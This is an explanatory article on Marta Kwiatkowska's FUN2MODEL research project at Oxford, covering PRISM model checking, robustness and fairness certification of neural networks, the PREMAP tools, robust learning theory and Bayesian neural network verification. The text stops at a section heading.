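# FUN2MODEL: Marta Kwiatkowska's project on provable guarantees for neural networks

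## The grant, the people and the PRISM model checker

FUN2MODEL is a research project at the University of Oxford on proving that systems containing neural networks behave safely. The computer scientist Marta Kwiatkowska led it with an Advanced Grant of about €2.4 million from the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funding body for basic research. It began on 1 October 2019 and aimed to extend automated verification to neural networks. Automated verification uses a computer program to prove that a system meets a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Kwiatkowska's group had spent nearly two decades building such programs, above all PRISM, for systems with random behaviour.

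### The grant and its aims

Kwiatkowska won the grant in the ERC's 2018 Advanced Grants competition (call ERC-2018-ADG). She was one of 222 scientists who shared €540 million, according to the University of Oxford's award notice, *Marta Kwiatkowska has been awarded a five year 2.4m euro ERC Advanced Grant*. *Project "FUN2MODEL" data sheet*, which reproduces EU grant data, lists an EU contribution of €2,417,890 and a five-year term ending on 30 September 2024.

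The project was later extended by a year. Casadomo (2022), a Spanish trade site that took its figures from CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, gave the end date as September 2025. The University of Oxford's *Job description and selection criteria* for two research posts set the contracts to expire on 30 September 2025. The Covid-19 pandemic may explain the extra year, since it struck five months after the project started, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*. That report covers October 2022 to March 2024 and was still the latest on CORDIS in February 2026, when there was no final report. The publication list, CORDIS's *From FUnction-based TO MOdel-based automated probabilistic reasoning for DEep Learning*, includes papers from conferences in 2026.

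The title of that list is also the full title of the project. A network that labels photographs is, mathematically, a function from pixels to labels, which training has fitted to associations in the data. The University of Oxford notice contrasts this "function-based" perception with model-based reasoning, which deals with causes, "what if" questions, beliefs and goals. A self-driving car has to recognise a pedestrian, which a function can do, but it also needs some model of where the pedestrian wants to go, how far to trust its own camera, and how the car and the pedestrian will react to each other.

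CORDIS lists four objectives:

1. techniques that guarantee safety, robustness and fairness for complex decisions based on machine learning;
2. a framework, based on game theory, for modelling several agents that have beliefs and goals and must coordinate;
3. a way to reason about the probabilities of a large system's behaviour by analysing its parts;
4. software, and case studies that test it for safety, trust, accountability and fairness.

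This programme is much wider than checking image classifiers, and the applicants knew that their existing tools would not be enough for it. The official objective, in CORDIS's *Robust deep learning that ensures safe and fair autonomous agents*, requires "a fundamental shift towards Bayesian methods", which express uncertainty as a probability distribution and revise it as data arrive. It also requires scalable techniques that differ from conventional probabilistic verification.

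### Probabilistic model checking

Kwiatkowska made her name in that conventional kind of verification. According to her University of Oxford biography, *Marta Kwiatkowska*, she studied computer science at the Jagiellonian University in Cracow, took her doctorate at Leicester and held a chair at Birmingham before coming to Oxford. She is Professor of Computing Systems there and also a professor at the Institute of Computer Science of the Polish Academy of Sciences, according to the Royal Society's *Professor Marta Kwiatkowska FRS*. Her field is probabilistic model checking, which exhaustively analyses a model with random steps to compute the probability that a specification holds.

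Suppose, for example, that a sender transmits a message over an unreliable channel, each attempt gets through with probability 0.9, and the sender gives up after three attempts. The model has five states, one for each attempt, plus success and failure. The model checker works backwards from the third attempt, where the probability of success is 0.9. At the second attempt it is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, because either this attempt works or it fails and the third remains. At the first it is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.999, which equals 1 − 0.1³.

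Now suppose that before each attempt the sender may choose a second channel, which works with probability 0.8. There is no longer a single probability to compute, because the result depends on the sender's choices. Models with both chance and choice are called Markov decision processes. The model checker finds the minimum probability over all possible ways of choosing. It works backwards as before and takes the worse option each time, which gives 0.8, then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.96 = 0.992, or 1 − 0.2³. A designer who doesn't know how the sender will choose can therefore guarantee a probability of 0.992 at most, which meets a specification of at least 0.99 but not one of at least 0.995.

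If the designer controls the sender, the same calculation with the better option at each step gives 0.999. It also gives the rule that achieves this value, which is to use the first channel every time. Computing an agent's choices so that they meet a specification or maximize a reward is called strategy synthesis.

Simulation could estimate these numbers from many random runs. Model checking covers every state and every choice, so its answer is exact for the model, up to numerical precision. The answer can still be wrong for the real system if the model is inaccurate. For example, 0.999 is wrong if the first channel really works only seven times in ten.

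### PRISM and its uses

PRISM automates this calculation for models far too large to do by hand. The user describes the system in a modelling language and states the specification in temporal logic, a formal language for claims about what happens over time. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2016), in *Probabilistic Model Checking with PRISM*, give the example of an airbag that must, with probability at least 0.999, deploy within 20 milliseconds of the trigger. Their main example is Bluetooth, where two devices must find each other before they can exchange data, while hopping pseudo-randomly between 32 frequencies. The team built a model from the official specification. It has 32 separate chains of random steps, each with more than 3 × 10¹⁰ states, and 17,179,869,184 possible starting configurations. PRISM calculated that the worst-case expected discovery time is no more than 5.17 seconds. A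 simulation would have sampled only a small fraction of the starting configurations and could have missed the worst one.

The theory behind PRISM dates from the late 1980s and early 1990s. Dave Parker worked on the implementation as Kwiatkowska's doctoral student at Birmingham, and the first official release followed in September 2001. According to PRISM's news log, the team moved to Oxford in 2007, downloads passed 50,000 in November 2015, and by January 2021 outside research teams had written more than 400 papers that used or built on the tool. The papers are a better measure of uptake than the downloads, since downloading takes little effort. Users have applied PRISM to communication and security protocols, power management, robot navigation, cell signalling and DNA circuits. The University of Oxford credits the method with finding flaws in real protocols, which their designers then corrected.

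PRISM's three creators, Kwiatkowska, Parker and Gethin Norman, received the HVC award for it in 2016 and the Test-of-Time Tool Award from ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, in 2024. Development continued through the FUN2MODEL years. Version 4.7, released in March 2021, added support for models in which an agent sees only part of its situation. Version 4.8, released in July 2023, added support for models whose probabilities are known only as ranges, which partly addresses the worry about the unreliable 0.9. Version 4.10 came out in January 2026.

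Much of the earlier growth took place under VERIWARE, Kwiatkowska's first ERC Advanced Grant, which ran from 2010 to 2016. Its subject was "everyware", the writer Adam Greenfield's word for computers that disappear into everyday objects. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, the project developed PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM to games between several agents, and found ways to repeat a verification quickly while a running system changes. It also took the group into medicine with HeartVerify, software that joins a model of a pacemaker to a model of a particular patient's heart, checks the pair for safety, and then computes timing delays that save energy without compromising safety.

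All this work dealt with systems whose behaviour somebody could write down. Near the end of their 2016 presentation, Kwiatkowska and colleagues discussed a component for which nobody could do this, the perception software of a self-driving car, which relies on machine learning. They wrote on their slides that it is "not clear how it works" and that it "does not offer guarantees".

### One pixel and a traffic light

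*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a paper from Kwiatkowska's group, reports tests on a network that classifies traffic lights. The images came from the company Nexar, which had released more than eighteen thousand dashboard-camera images for a public contest, each labelled as showing a green light, a red light or no light. Changing one pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90% confidence. The researchers then took 1,000 images, set aside those the network already classified as green, and tried to make it classify the other 500 as green. They succeeded with every one, altering an average of 3.23 entries per image. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018), which repeats the test, identifies the network as the winner of the contest, with an accuracy above 90%.

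An altered image of this kind is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that a neural network gives a wrong answer. The network lacked local robustness, the property that no input within a stated distance of a given input changes the network's decision. In symbols, f(y) = f(x) for every y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ d, where f(x) is the decision on input x and d is the stated distance. Robustness depends on how distance is measured. The traffic-light test counted altered entries, so a large change to one pixel counted as small. A measure that adds up changes in brightness would treat that change as larger than a haze over the whole picture only if the haze were faint enough.

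One bad pixel is enough to refute local robustness, but failed attacks cannot prove it, however many there are. Proving it requires a certificate, a computed proof that a property holds for every input in a stated region. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) uses "certification" in this sense, for provable guarantees about individual decisions. A certificate is useful only if the method behind it is sound, meaning that it never declares a false property proved. A sound method may still fail to prove some true properties, which leaves the user without an answer, but an unsound method could wrongly certify the traffic light example as robust.

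### The 2017 verification paper

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) made the group's first attempt at such proofs in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. They presented their method at a verification conference in 2017, two years before FUN2MODEL began. The work drew on a British grant for research on mobile robots.

They first addressed the lack of a specification. Ideally an image classifier would agree with human perception, but nobody can write human perception down as a formula. Local robustness requires only the judgement that all images sufficiently close to a given one show the same thing, so nobody has to define a red light. However, the property concerns consistency rather than correctness, so a network that calls a red light green, and does the same for every nearby image, is still robust at that point.

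In their method, the user supplies an image, a region around it in which the class should not change, and a family of manipulations, such as scratches or changes of camera angle. The region contains infinitely many points, so the program replaces it with a finite grid and searches the grid exhaustively for a misclassification. It searches with Z3, a solver that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can all hold. To keep the work manageable, the program carries the region through the network layer by layer, refining it as it goes. If it finds no misclassification, the decision is safe for that region and those manipulations. If it finds one, the user has an adversarial example to show to a human tester or use in further training. On a network for small colour photographs, the tool found slightly altered images of cars that the network classified as a bird, a frog, an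 aeroplane and a horse.

The guarantee depends on the grid being fine enough that no change of class is missed between neighbouring points. Huang and colleagues defend this assumption for images because pixels take whole-number values from 0 to 255. They also concede that going through the region in unit steps is "exhaustive, albeit impractical". A standard image of a handwritten digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If each may stay as it is or move one step up or down, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ variants, or about 10³⁷⁴, compared with about 10¹⁰ states in each of the Bluetooth chains.

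PRISM's method does not carry over directly to neural networks, and size is only part of the reason. A model checker like PRISM needs states it can list and known probabilities for the transitions between them. It can handle billions of states because they come from a short description with a lot of repetition, which it can store compactly. A trained network has no such description. Even the small digit classifier that Huang and colleagues cite has over 60,000 numerical parameters, all set by training, and 21,632 neurons in its first layer. A trained network also has no random steps. Verifying it means determining whether any input in a continuous region changes its answer, and working backwards from state to state does not settle that.

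### The collaborators

FUN2MODEL divided the problem among several lines of work, each with its own small team. Parker and Norman, whom the University of Oxford names as the project's senior researchers, provided continuity with PRISM. Parker was still at Birmingham when the project began and joined as an external collaborator, according to the University of Oxford's *Projects*. The other names in the table recur in the papers that CORDIS lists. The dates of their posts come from the University of Oxford's *Marta Kwiatkowska*, which records everyone who has worked in her group.

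| Line of work | Collaborators | Place in the project |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian neural networks, whose weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values | Matthew Wicker, Luca Laurenti, Andrea Patane | Wicker: doctoral student from 2018, research associate 2021–22. Laurenti and Patane: research officers, 2019–21 and 2020–21 |
| Preimages, the sets of inputs for which a network's output meets a given condition | Xiyue Zhang, Benjie Wang, Huan Zhang | Xiyue Zhang: research associate, 2022–24. Wang: doctoral student, 2019–23. Huan Zhang: co-author from outside the group |
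| Learning theory: how much data a learner needs in order to become robust | Pascale Gourdeau, Varun Kanade, James Worrell | Gourdeau: doctoral student, 2017–23. Kanade and Worrell: her supervisors, with Kwiatkowska |
| Games between agents that perceive through neural networks | Rui Yan, Gabriel Santos | Research associates, 2021–24 and from 2020 |

Most of the junior researchers left before the funding ended. Santos, whose doctoral thesis was on verifying stochastic games, stayed nearly to the end, leaving on 19 June 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Gabriel Santos*.

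## Proofs about fixed neural networks

A network's weights stay fixed after training, and a program can then try to prove properties of the network. The group's 2017 method did this by searching a grid of points around an image. FUN2MODEL's later methods mostly compute bounds on the output that hold for every input in a region, so they need no grid.

### Computing a certificate

A typical network alternates weighted sums, which are easy to bound, with a simple nonlinear function at each neuron. This function is usually ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

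For example, a tiny network might have one input x, between −1 and 1, and the output y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), with its decision counted as safe whenever y is at least 0. The crudest way to check safety is to bound each neuron separately. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are each at most 1, so y ≥ 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound does not prove the decision safe, because it allows negative values of y. It is loose because it is calculated as if both neurons could reach 1 at the same input, but the first reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1.

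Linear relaxation replaces a network's nonlinear steps with straight-line upper and lower bounds. If the input z of a ReLU ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the best upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Here that gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. These two bounds add up to 1 for every x, so y ≥ 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which is a certificate for the whole interval.

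In a deeper network, the program works backwards from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons, replaces each neuron with a line, and repeats this layer by layer until only the input is left. To get a lower bound on the output, it uses the upper line for neurons that lower the output and a lower line αz for neurons that raise it, where α is a tunable number from 0 to 1. A neuron whose input never changes sign in the region needs no approximation, since its ReLU is exactly 0 or z.

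Each replacement can only weaken the bound, so the method is sound. It also takes much less computation than an exact analysis, which may have to treat every combination of active and inactive neurons separately. Their number grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

### PREMAP

If we replace 1.5 by 0.5, the output becomes y = 0.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The same lines give y ≥ −0.5, and no better method could prove safety, because y = −0.5 at x = 1. A tool with only yes-or-no output would return no, but a designer may want to know which inputs are safe. We can find them by splitting the interval at x = 0. On the right half, the first neuron gives x and the second gives 0, so y is exactly 0.5 − x, which is at least 0 up to x = 0.5. The left half is a mirror image, so the decision is safe exactly when |x| ≤ 0.5, which is half of the inputs.

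These safe inputs are the preimage of the condition y ≥ 0. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, automated this kind of reasoning. Their tool can compute an under-approximation, a set that lies wholly inside the preimage, so that everything in it is guaranteed to qualify. It works in four steps:

1. **Bound.** The user states the output condition as linear inequalities. Backward bounding turns each of them into an inequality on the inputs, and together these enclose a polytope, a shape with flat sides, in which the condition certainly holds. In the small example the first inequality is −0.5 ≥ 0, which is never true, so the first polytope is empty.
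2. **Choose a region.** The tool draws random points in each region and estimates how much of the preimage the polytope there misses. It turns next to the region with the largest gap.
3. **Split.** It cuts that region in two, either halfway along one input or according to the sign of one neuron's input. In the example both kinds of cut fall at x = 0. Halving inputs works well when there are few of them, but images have hundreds of pixels and need cuts on neurons.
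4. **Repeat.** It bounds the two new regions and continues until the polytopes cover a target share of the preimage. The user can stop it at any time and keep the polytopes found so far.

The random points only guide the search, so they cannot cause a polytope to include an unsafe input. The polytopes do not overlap, so their total volume gives a lower bound on the share of inputs that meet the condition. In one test, Zhang and colleagues' method took 5.6 seconds to show that a collision-avoidance network for aircraft gave the correct advice, "clear of conflict", for at least 90.8% of the inputs in a chosen scenario. That percentage counts every input equally, however rarely it occurs in flight.

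The comparison with exact computation used a simpler task, in which a network with 20 hidden neurons assigns each position in a square to one of four parking lots. An exact method took 3,111 seconds to compute the preimage for the first lot, which it described with 10 polytopes. PREMAP took 1.1 seconds and covered about 96% of the preimage with 4 polytopes. Most of that speedup comes from accepting an approximation, since Invprop, another approximate method, covered about 92% in 2.6 seconds.

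PREMAP's performance on images drops quickly as the patch being analysed grows. On a handwritten-digit classifier with six layers of 100 neurons, it certified a 3 × 3 patch at the centre of an image for all possible pixel values in the patch, using a single polytope. For a 4 × 4 patch, it took over eight minutes and used 678 polytopes, but covered only 43% of the preimage.

### The 2025 follow-up and the state of the art

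*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) introduced an improved version, PREMAP2. It draws fresh random points as regions shrink and chooses which neuron to split on by how loose the linear bounds are at that neuron. The new way of choosing neurons helped most. The table gives the average share of the preimage covered in ten runs, with a ten-minute limit.

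| Task | PREMAP | PREMAP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a parking lot | 92% in 0.94 s | 100% in 0.21 s |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 91% in 3.9 s | 96% in 0.8 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 49% at the limit | 75% in 30 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 27% at the limit | 78% in 21 s |
| Rejoining a lead aircraft | 0% at the limit | 47% at about the limit |

These figures somewhat overstate the new version's advantage, because Björklund and colleagues made both tools split on neurons. In the earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the original tool split on inputs and covered 75% of the preimage for the last task in about three minutes. The timings come from separate experiments and are only roughly comparable, but splitting on inputs can still be better for networks with few inputs.

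The advance is clearer on images. The researchers placed patches of between 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 pixels on photographs of traffic signs, to represent stickers or graffiti, and allowed every possible colouring of the patch. On a fully connected network, PREMAP2 finished 79% of the harder cases within ten minutes, compared with 32% for PREMAP. On a convolutional network, the kind designed for images, PREMAP2 finished 68% and PREMAP 30%.

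Both networks are small. The fully connected one has three layers of 300 neurons and about 1.1 million weights. The convolutional one has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. It has fewer weights but is harder to analyse, because its first layer alone has 28,800 neurons that may need splitting.

PREMAP2 also estimates its volumes by sampling and gives confidence intervals for them. The stated share of safe inputs therefore has a small statistical error, but the guarantee for the inputs inside a polytope is still certain. With 2,000 samples, most of the intervals were less than one percentage point wide.

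Tools that only have to answer yes or no can handle larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools. The test problems included aircraft collision avoidance, a vision transformer and VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, entered every category. Like PREMAP, it combines linear bounds with splitting. Huan Zhang, a co-author of PREMAP, is one of its two team leaders.

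A tool can enter a category without solving every problem in it, since it scores zero on a problem if it runs out of time. A wrong answer loses 150 points and a correct one earns 10, so the rules strongly favour sound tools.

### Fairness and graphs

Kwiatkowska's group has also extended certification to text, fairness and networks that classify graphs. In *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022) certified that similar people get similar results, meaning that |f(x′) − f(x″)| ≤ δ for every pair of people x′ and x″ whose distance is at most ε. The distance can ignore race or sex, so two people who differ only in that respect count as identical.

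This problem is harder than local robustness, which fixes one input and varies the other, because here both inputs vary over the whole input space. Benussi and colleagues bounded the nonlinear steps with connected straight-line segments and passed the result to a standard optimisation program. They obtained useful certificates on four standard datasets, for networks with up to thousands of neurons.

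Graph neural networks classify items by their links as well as their own features, for example to detect fraud. In *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025) present GNNev, a tool that checks whether an attacker could change a classification by adding or removing a limited number of links and altering features within set ranges. It is exact, so given enough time it either proves robustness or finds an attack. Earlier exact methods covered only networks that add up the information from an item's neighbours. GNNev also handles those that take the maximum or the average.

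### When robustness can be learned

A verifier can show that a trained network is not robust, but not whether more training data would have helped. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) studied that question mathematically in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, which is dated less than three weeks before the grant began.

In their setting each input is a string of n bits, and a true rule c gives it the label 0 or 1. A learner sees random examples with their labels and produces a guess h at the rule. An adversary may then flip up to ρ bits of a new input x. The robust risk is the probability that the adversary can reach a string on which the guess is wrong:

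R(h, c) = P(there is a z within ρ flips of x such that h(z) ≠ c(z)),

where x comes from the same distribution D as the examples. This definition compares the guess with the true label of the altered input. A common alternative compares it with the label of the original input, which is closer to local robustness. Under that alternative even the true rule can fail, because flipping a bit may really change the correct answer.

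The first result is that efficient robust learning is impossible if the learner can assume nothing about D, even against an adversary who flips a single bit. Learning is efficient if the number of examples it needs grows no faster than a polynomial in n. The only exceptions are trivial cases with one possible rule, or two that disagree on every input.

To see why, suppose the true rule is either "copy the first bit" or "copy the second bit", and the two bits are equal in every example. The learner can't tell which rule is true, however much data it has. This doesn't hurt ordinary accuracy, because both rules give the right answer on every natural input. But flipping either bit makes the rules disagree, so whatever the learner guesses, its robust risk is at least one half under one of the two rules.

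Gourdeau and colleagues then assumed the uniform distribution, in which every string is equally likely, and a very simple kind of rule, the monotone conjunction. Such a rule outputs 1 exactly when all the bits on a certain list are 1. Here the answer depends on how many bits the adversary may flip:

- If ρ = O(log n), meaning at most a constant multiple of log n, efficient robust learning is possible. This also holds for other distributions in which flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a constant factor.
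- If ρ = ω(log n), meaning that ρ grows faster than any constant multiple of log n, it is impossible.

The paper therefore calls log n "essentially the threshold". This is because long conjunctions almost never output 1. For example, two rules might each require a different set of 20 bits to be 1. A random string has about a one-in-a-million chance of satisfying each rule, so 10,000 examples will very probably all be labelled 0, making it impossible to tell which rule is true. But at least half of all strings already have ten or more of the second rule's bits set to 1. An adversary who can flip ten bits can set the rest to 1, and the two rules then almost always disagree.

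With FUN2MODEL funding, the group then studied decision lists, which are chains of if–then–else tests, in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022). Decision lists have the same threshold.

In *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) studied learners that can make queries as well as receive examples. Querying the labels of points near its examples does not raise a learner's threshold for conjunctions under the uniform distribution. The learner gains much more if it can check whether its guess is right everywhere within a given distance of an example, and receive a counterexample if not. When that distance equals the adversary's reach, robust learning becomes possible for some kinds of rule, including conjunctions, with no assumption about the data. It remains impossible for many kinds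 of rule if the distance is any shorter. In practice, a program that searches for attacks could perform this check, though imperfectly.

The log n threshold applies only to these simple rules and doesn't measure how many changed pixels an image classifier can tolerate. The impossibility result is more general and covers neural networks that take strings of bits as input. Neither result prevents a verifier from certifying a particular network on a particular region. In 2019 the researchers suggested that being correct everywhere near a point may be "asking for too much".

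### What a proof leaves out

A certificate covers only the region it was proved for. The first small network above is safe for every x from −1 to 1, but at x = 3, which the proof does not cover, its output is −1.5. PREMAP's polytopes have the same limit, since the user chooses the region the tool analyses.

The specification may also be wrong. In the parking test, the polytopes show where the network chooses the first lot, but not whether it should choose that lot there. The fairness certificates depend on a measure of how similar two people are, which comes from an expert or from data. If the measure treats postcode as a legitimate difference and postcode reveals race, the network can be certified as fair and still discriminate.

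A third gap is rounding. Most verifiers analyse networks as if arithmetic were exact, but computers round numbers when they run them. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested the effect of rounding on a certifier that had a formal proof of correctness. Unlike PREMAP, this certifier relies on a single limit on how fast the network's output can change. Murray found false certificates for all three image classifiers he examined, but only for changes to an image that were far too small to be of practical interest. A search of the test images found none for changes of the usual size.

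Murray then altered the weights of a digit classifier to add a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract the effect in the next layer. The two steps almost cancel in exact arithmetic, and the certificates do not change, but in rounded arithmetic they leave large errors. The classifier's accuracy barely moved, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. Rounding is a minor problem for ordinary networks of this kind but a real one if an attacker can supply the weights. Murray's own certifier avoids the problem by adding a proven limit on the rounding error.

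Ladner and colleagues, who organised the 2026 competition, met the same difficulty with counterexamples, because one that a tool finds may fail when another program runs the network. They now require the input to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against a rival tool that reports a proof.

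### Testing where proof is out of reach

Murray's search for false certificates was a test, and he notes that it was incomplete, so 24 is a minimum. Testing needs no access to a network's weights and works at any size, which makes it the practical choice for many large systems. Kwiatkowska also used testing in a 2025 study with Pedro Orvalho, which examined whether language models understand computer code. They rewrote programs in ways that leave their behaviour unchanged, such as renaming variables. If a rewrite changes a model's prediction of the program's output, the model has not followed what the program does. Unchanged predictions, like failed attacks on an image classifier, prove nothing about untested cases.

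## Probabilities computed for uncertain networks and interacting agents

Many different settings of a network's weights can fit the same training data almost equally well but give different outputs on unfamiliar inputs. A certificate for one fixed network does not account for these differences. A Bayesian neural network represents them with a probability distribution over its weights. Training starts with a prior distribution and uses Bayes' rule to update it on the training data, which produces the posterior distribution.

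Evidence that such networks also resist adversarial examples was promising but incomplete. In experiments, their uncertainty often rose on altered inputs. Researchers had also proved them robust to a common class of attacks, but only by assuming unlimited data, infinitely wide networks and perfect training, conditions that no real network meets. An attacker can also target the uncertainty estimate. In *Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis partly aligned with FUN2MODEL, Wicker (2021) argues that anecdotal evidence of robustness is not enough for safety-critical use.

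Before the grant began, *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2019) estimated the probability of an adversarial example by sampling, so the estimate was accurate only with a chosen level of confidence. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) replaced the estimate with a lower bound that is certain to hold for the given posterior.

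### Two kinds of robustness

Let T be a region of inputs and S the set of safe outputs. Probabilistic robustness is the posterior probability that a network drawn from the distribution is safe on the whole region:

P_safe(T, S) = P(f^w(x) is in S for every x in T),

where f^w is the network with weights w. The probability comes only from the weights. There is no assumption about how likely each input is, so an attacker may choose the worst one.

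A Bayesian neural network normally makes a decision by averaging over its posterior. The decision is the average output when it predicts a number, and the class with the highest average probability when it classifies. Decision robustness means that this decision is safe for every x in T.

Neither property guarantees the other. If outputs must be positive, and 99% of the networks output 0.5 while the rest output −100, probabilistic robustness is 0.99. But the decision is unsafe because the average output is about −0.5. The next example shows the reverse.

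### Adding up boxes of weights

Suppose a network has a single weight w and output y = w·x. The posterior for w is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The input x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the output is safe if y ≥ 0.45. For positive w the worst input is 0.9, so the output is safe for every input exactly when w ≥ 0.5. The true value of P_safe is the probability that w ≥ 0.5, which is 0.841.

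A larger network has no such simple description of its safe weights. The group's algorithm finds some of them in four steps:

1. Draw weights from the posterior and put a box around them, allowing each weight to vary within an interval.
2. Propagate the input region and the box through the network together, to bound every output they can produce. Each product of a weight and an input has its extremes at the ends of their intervals, so four multiplications are enough to bound it. Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds at a higher cost.
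3. Keep the box if all these outputs are safe.
4. Compute the posterior probability of each box kept and add these up, without counting overlaps twice.

In the example, the box [0.5, 1.5] passes because its smallest output is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. It covers the weights within one standard deviation of the mean, so its probability is 0.683. The box [1.5, 2.5] also passes and adds 0.157, for a total of 0.840. The missing 0.001 is the probability of weights above 2.5, which are safe but lie in neither box.

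Boxes of unsafe weights give an upper bound on P_safe in the same way. An attack can help find these boxes by supplying a bad input. At x = 0.9, every weight from −0.5 to 0.5 gives an unsafe output. These weights have probability 0.157, so P_safe is at most 0.843.

The average output in this example is x, which is never below 0.9, so the decision is robust even though about 16% of the individual networks are unsafe. For classification, the algorithm bounds the decision by taking the lowest probability that the correct class can have in each box and averaging these values, counting everything outside the boxes as zero. If the correct class has a probability of at least 0.9 throughout boxes with total probability 0.84, its average probability is at least 0.756.

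### What the tests found

In *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), Wicker, Patane and colleagues applied the method to a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The system consists of 40 Bayesian networks, each with 125 hidden neurons, which advise a pilot to continue or to turn weakly or strongly to one side. They divided the possible encounters into 1.8 million small regions and counted a region as safe if P_safe was certainly above 0.98, and as unsafe if it was certainly below 0.05.

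Wicker and colleagues reported that about 74% of the regions were safe, 20% unsafe and 6% undecided after 61 hours of computation. The system's ordinary accuracy was 92%, so roughly 18% of its decisions were correct but not robust. Strong turns had the lowest share of regions certified safe, at 53% to 55%. They suspected that the training data contained too few strong turns.

These percentages are hard to reconcile with the paper's stated settings of five boxes per calculation, each extending 2.5 standard deviations either side of the sampled weights. For one weight, such an interval has a probability of at most 0.988. The posterior treats the weights as independent, so the probability of a box is the product over all of them. Each network has more than 1,000 weights, and 0.988 to the power of 1,000 is less than one in 100,000, so five boxes cannot add up to anything near 0.98. Even a single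 box centred on the mean would need to extend more than four standard deviations each way to reach that probability. The argument for adding up boxes is still valid, but the published percentages need an explanation before anyone relies on them as certificates.

The same problem affects the paper's image tests, which used similar boxes on larger networks. One network, with 128 hidden neurons, classified handwritten digits. Its decisions were reportedly robust on average when every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.075. The researchers also gave it pictures of clothing, which belong to none of its classes, and reported that no change of up to 0.06 per pixel could push its confidence in any digit above 0.4. This specification is useful for a Bayesian network because it requires low confidence on inputs that belong to none of the network's classes.

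The largest network in the paper had 471,000 parameters and distinguished two German traffic signs in colour images. Wicker and colleagues reported certifying 53.8% of 250 test images against very small changes, at most 2/255 per pixel value. They also reported that the network stayed uncertain on 398 of 400 images of random noise and on eight of ten nonsense signs.

With ordinary training, the network was 98% accurate, but the researchers could not certify any of the tested images. For the certified version, they used a training method from *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021), which favours weights that still fit the data after worst-case changes to the inputs. This version's accuracy was only a little above 70%, on a task where guessing gives about 50%, and the researchers judged this too low for deployment.

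By 2024 the group had extended the tests to medical images, and the method to networks with four hidden layers and more than 16,000 input values. The guarantees of uncertainty held for random noise but failed for some more structured kinds of unfamiliar image, which a deployed system is more likely to receive.

Verifying a fixed network is already hard, and here the verification must also cover the space of weights. Wicker and colleagues say that the amount of computation and the looseness of the bounds both grow quadratically with the number of neurons in successive layers. The limit may be harsher than that, because the probability of a box of weights is a product over the weights, and for a box of fixed relative width it shrinks exponentially as weights are added.

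Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method for approximating the posterior, avoids this problem because it produces a finite list of sampled networks, each of which can be treated as a box of zero width. This makes the calculation straightforward, but the guarantee covers only the sampled networks. The other common method, variational inference, fits a normal distribution to the posterior. With either method, the certificate applies to an approximation, because nobody can compute the exact posterior of a realistic network.

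### The worst quarter of outcomes

An average can hide rare but serious failures. In *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore bounded the average over only the worst outcomes, a measure known in finance as conditional value at risk. They scored each prediction by subtracting the probability of the correct class from that of the most probable wrong class, so scores run from −1 (confidently right) to 1 (confidently wrong).

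For a network that classifies clothing, the average score under pixel noise was −0.19, which looks acceptable, but the average was 0.44 over the worst half of outcomes and 0.89 over the worst quarter. A digit classifier's average was below −0.98 even over its worst quarter. All these figures have a margin of ±0.1.

The method draws random inputs as well as random weights, and its bounds hold with a stated confidence, such as 95%, so Zhang and colleagues call its approximation of the outputs "probabilistically sound" in the conference abstract. The method needed 2,520 samples for the digit classifier's overall average, but 38,844 for its worst quarter. On digits it took 4.1 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for an earlier tool, BNN-DP, and its bounds were much tighter. But BNN-DP bounds the average output for every input in a region, whereas the new method averages over random inputs and can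 miss a damaging input that is rarely drawn.

### Reaching a goal

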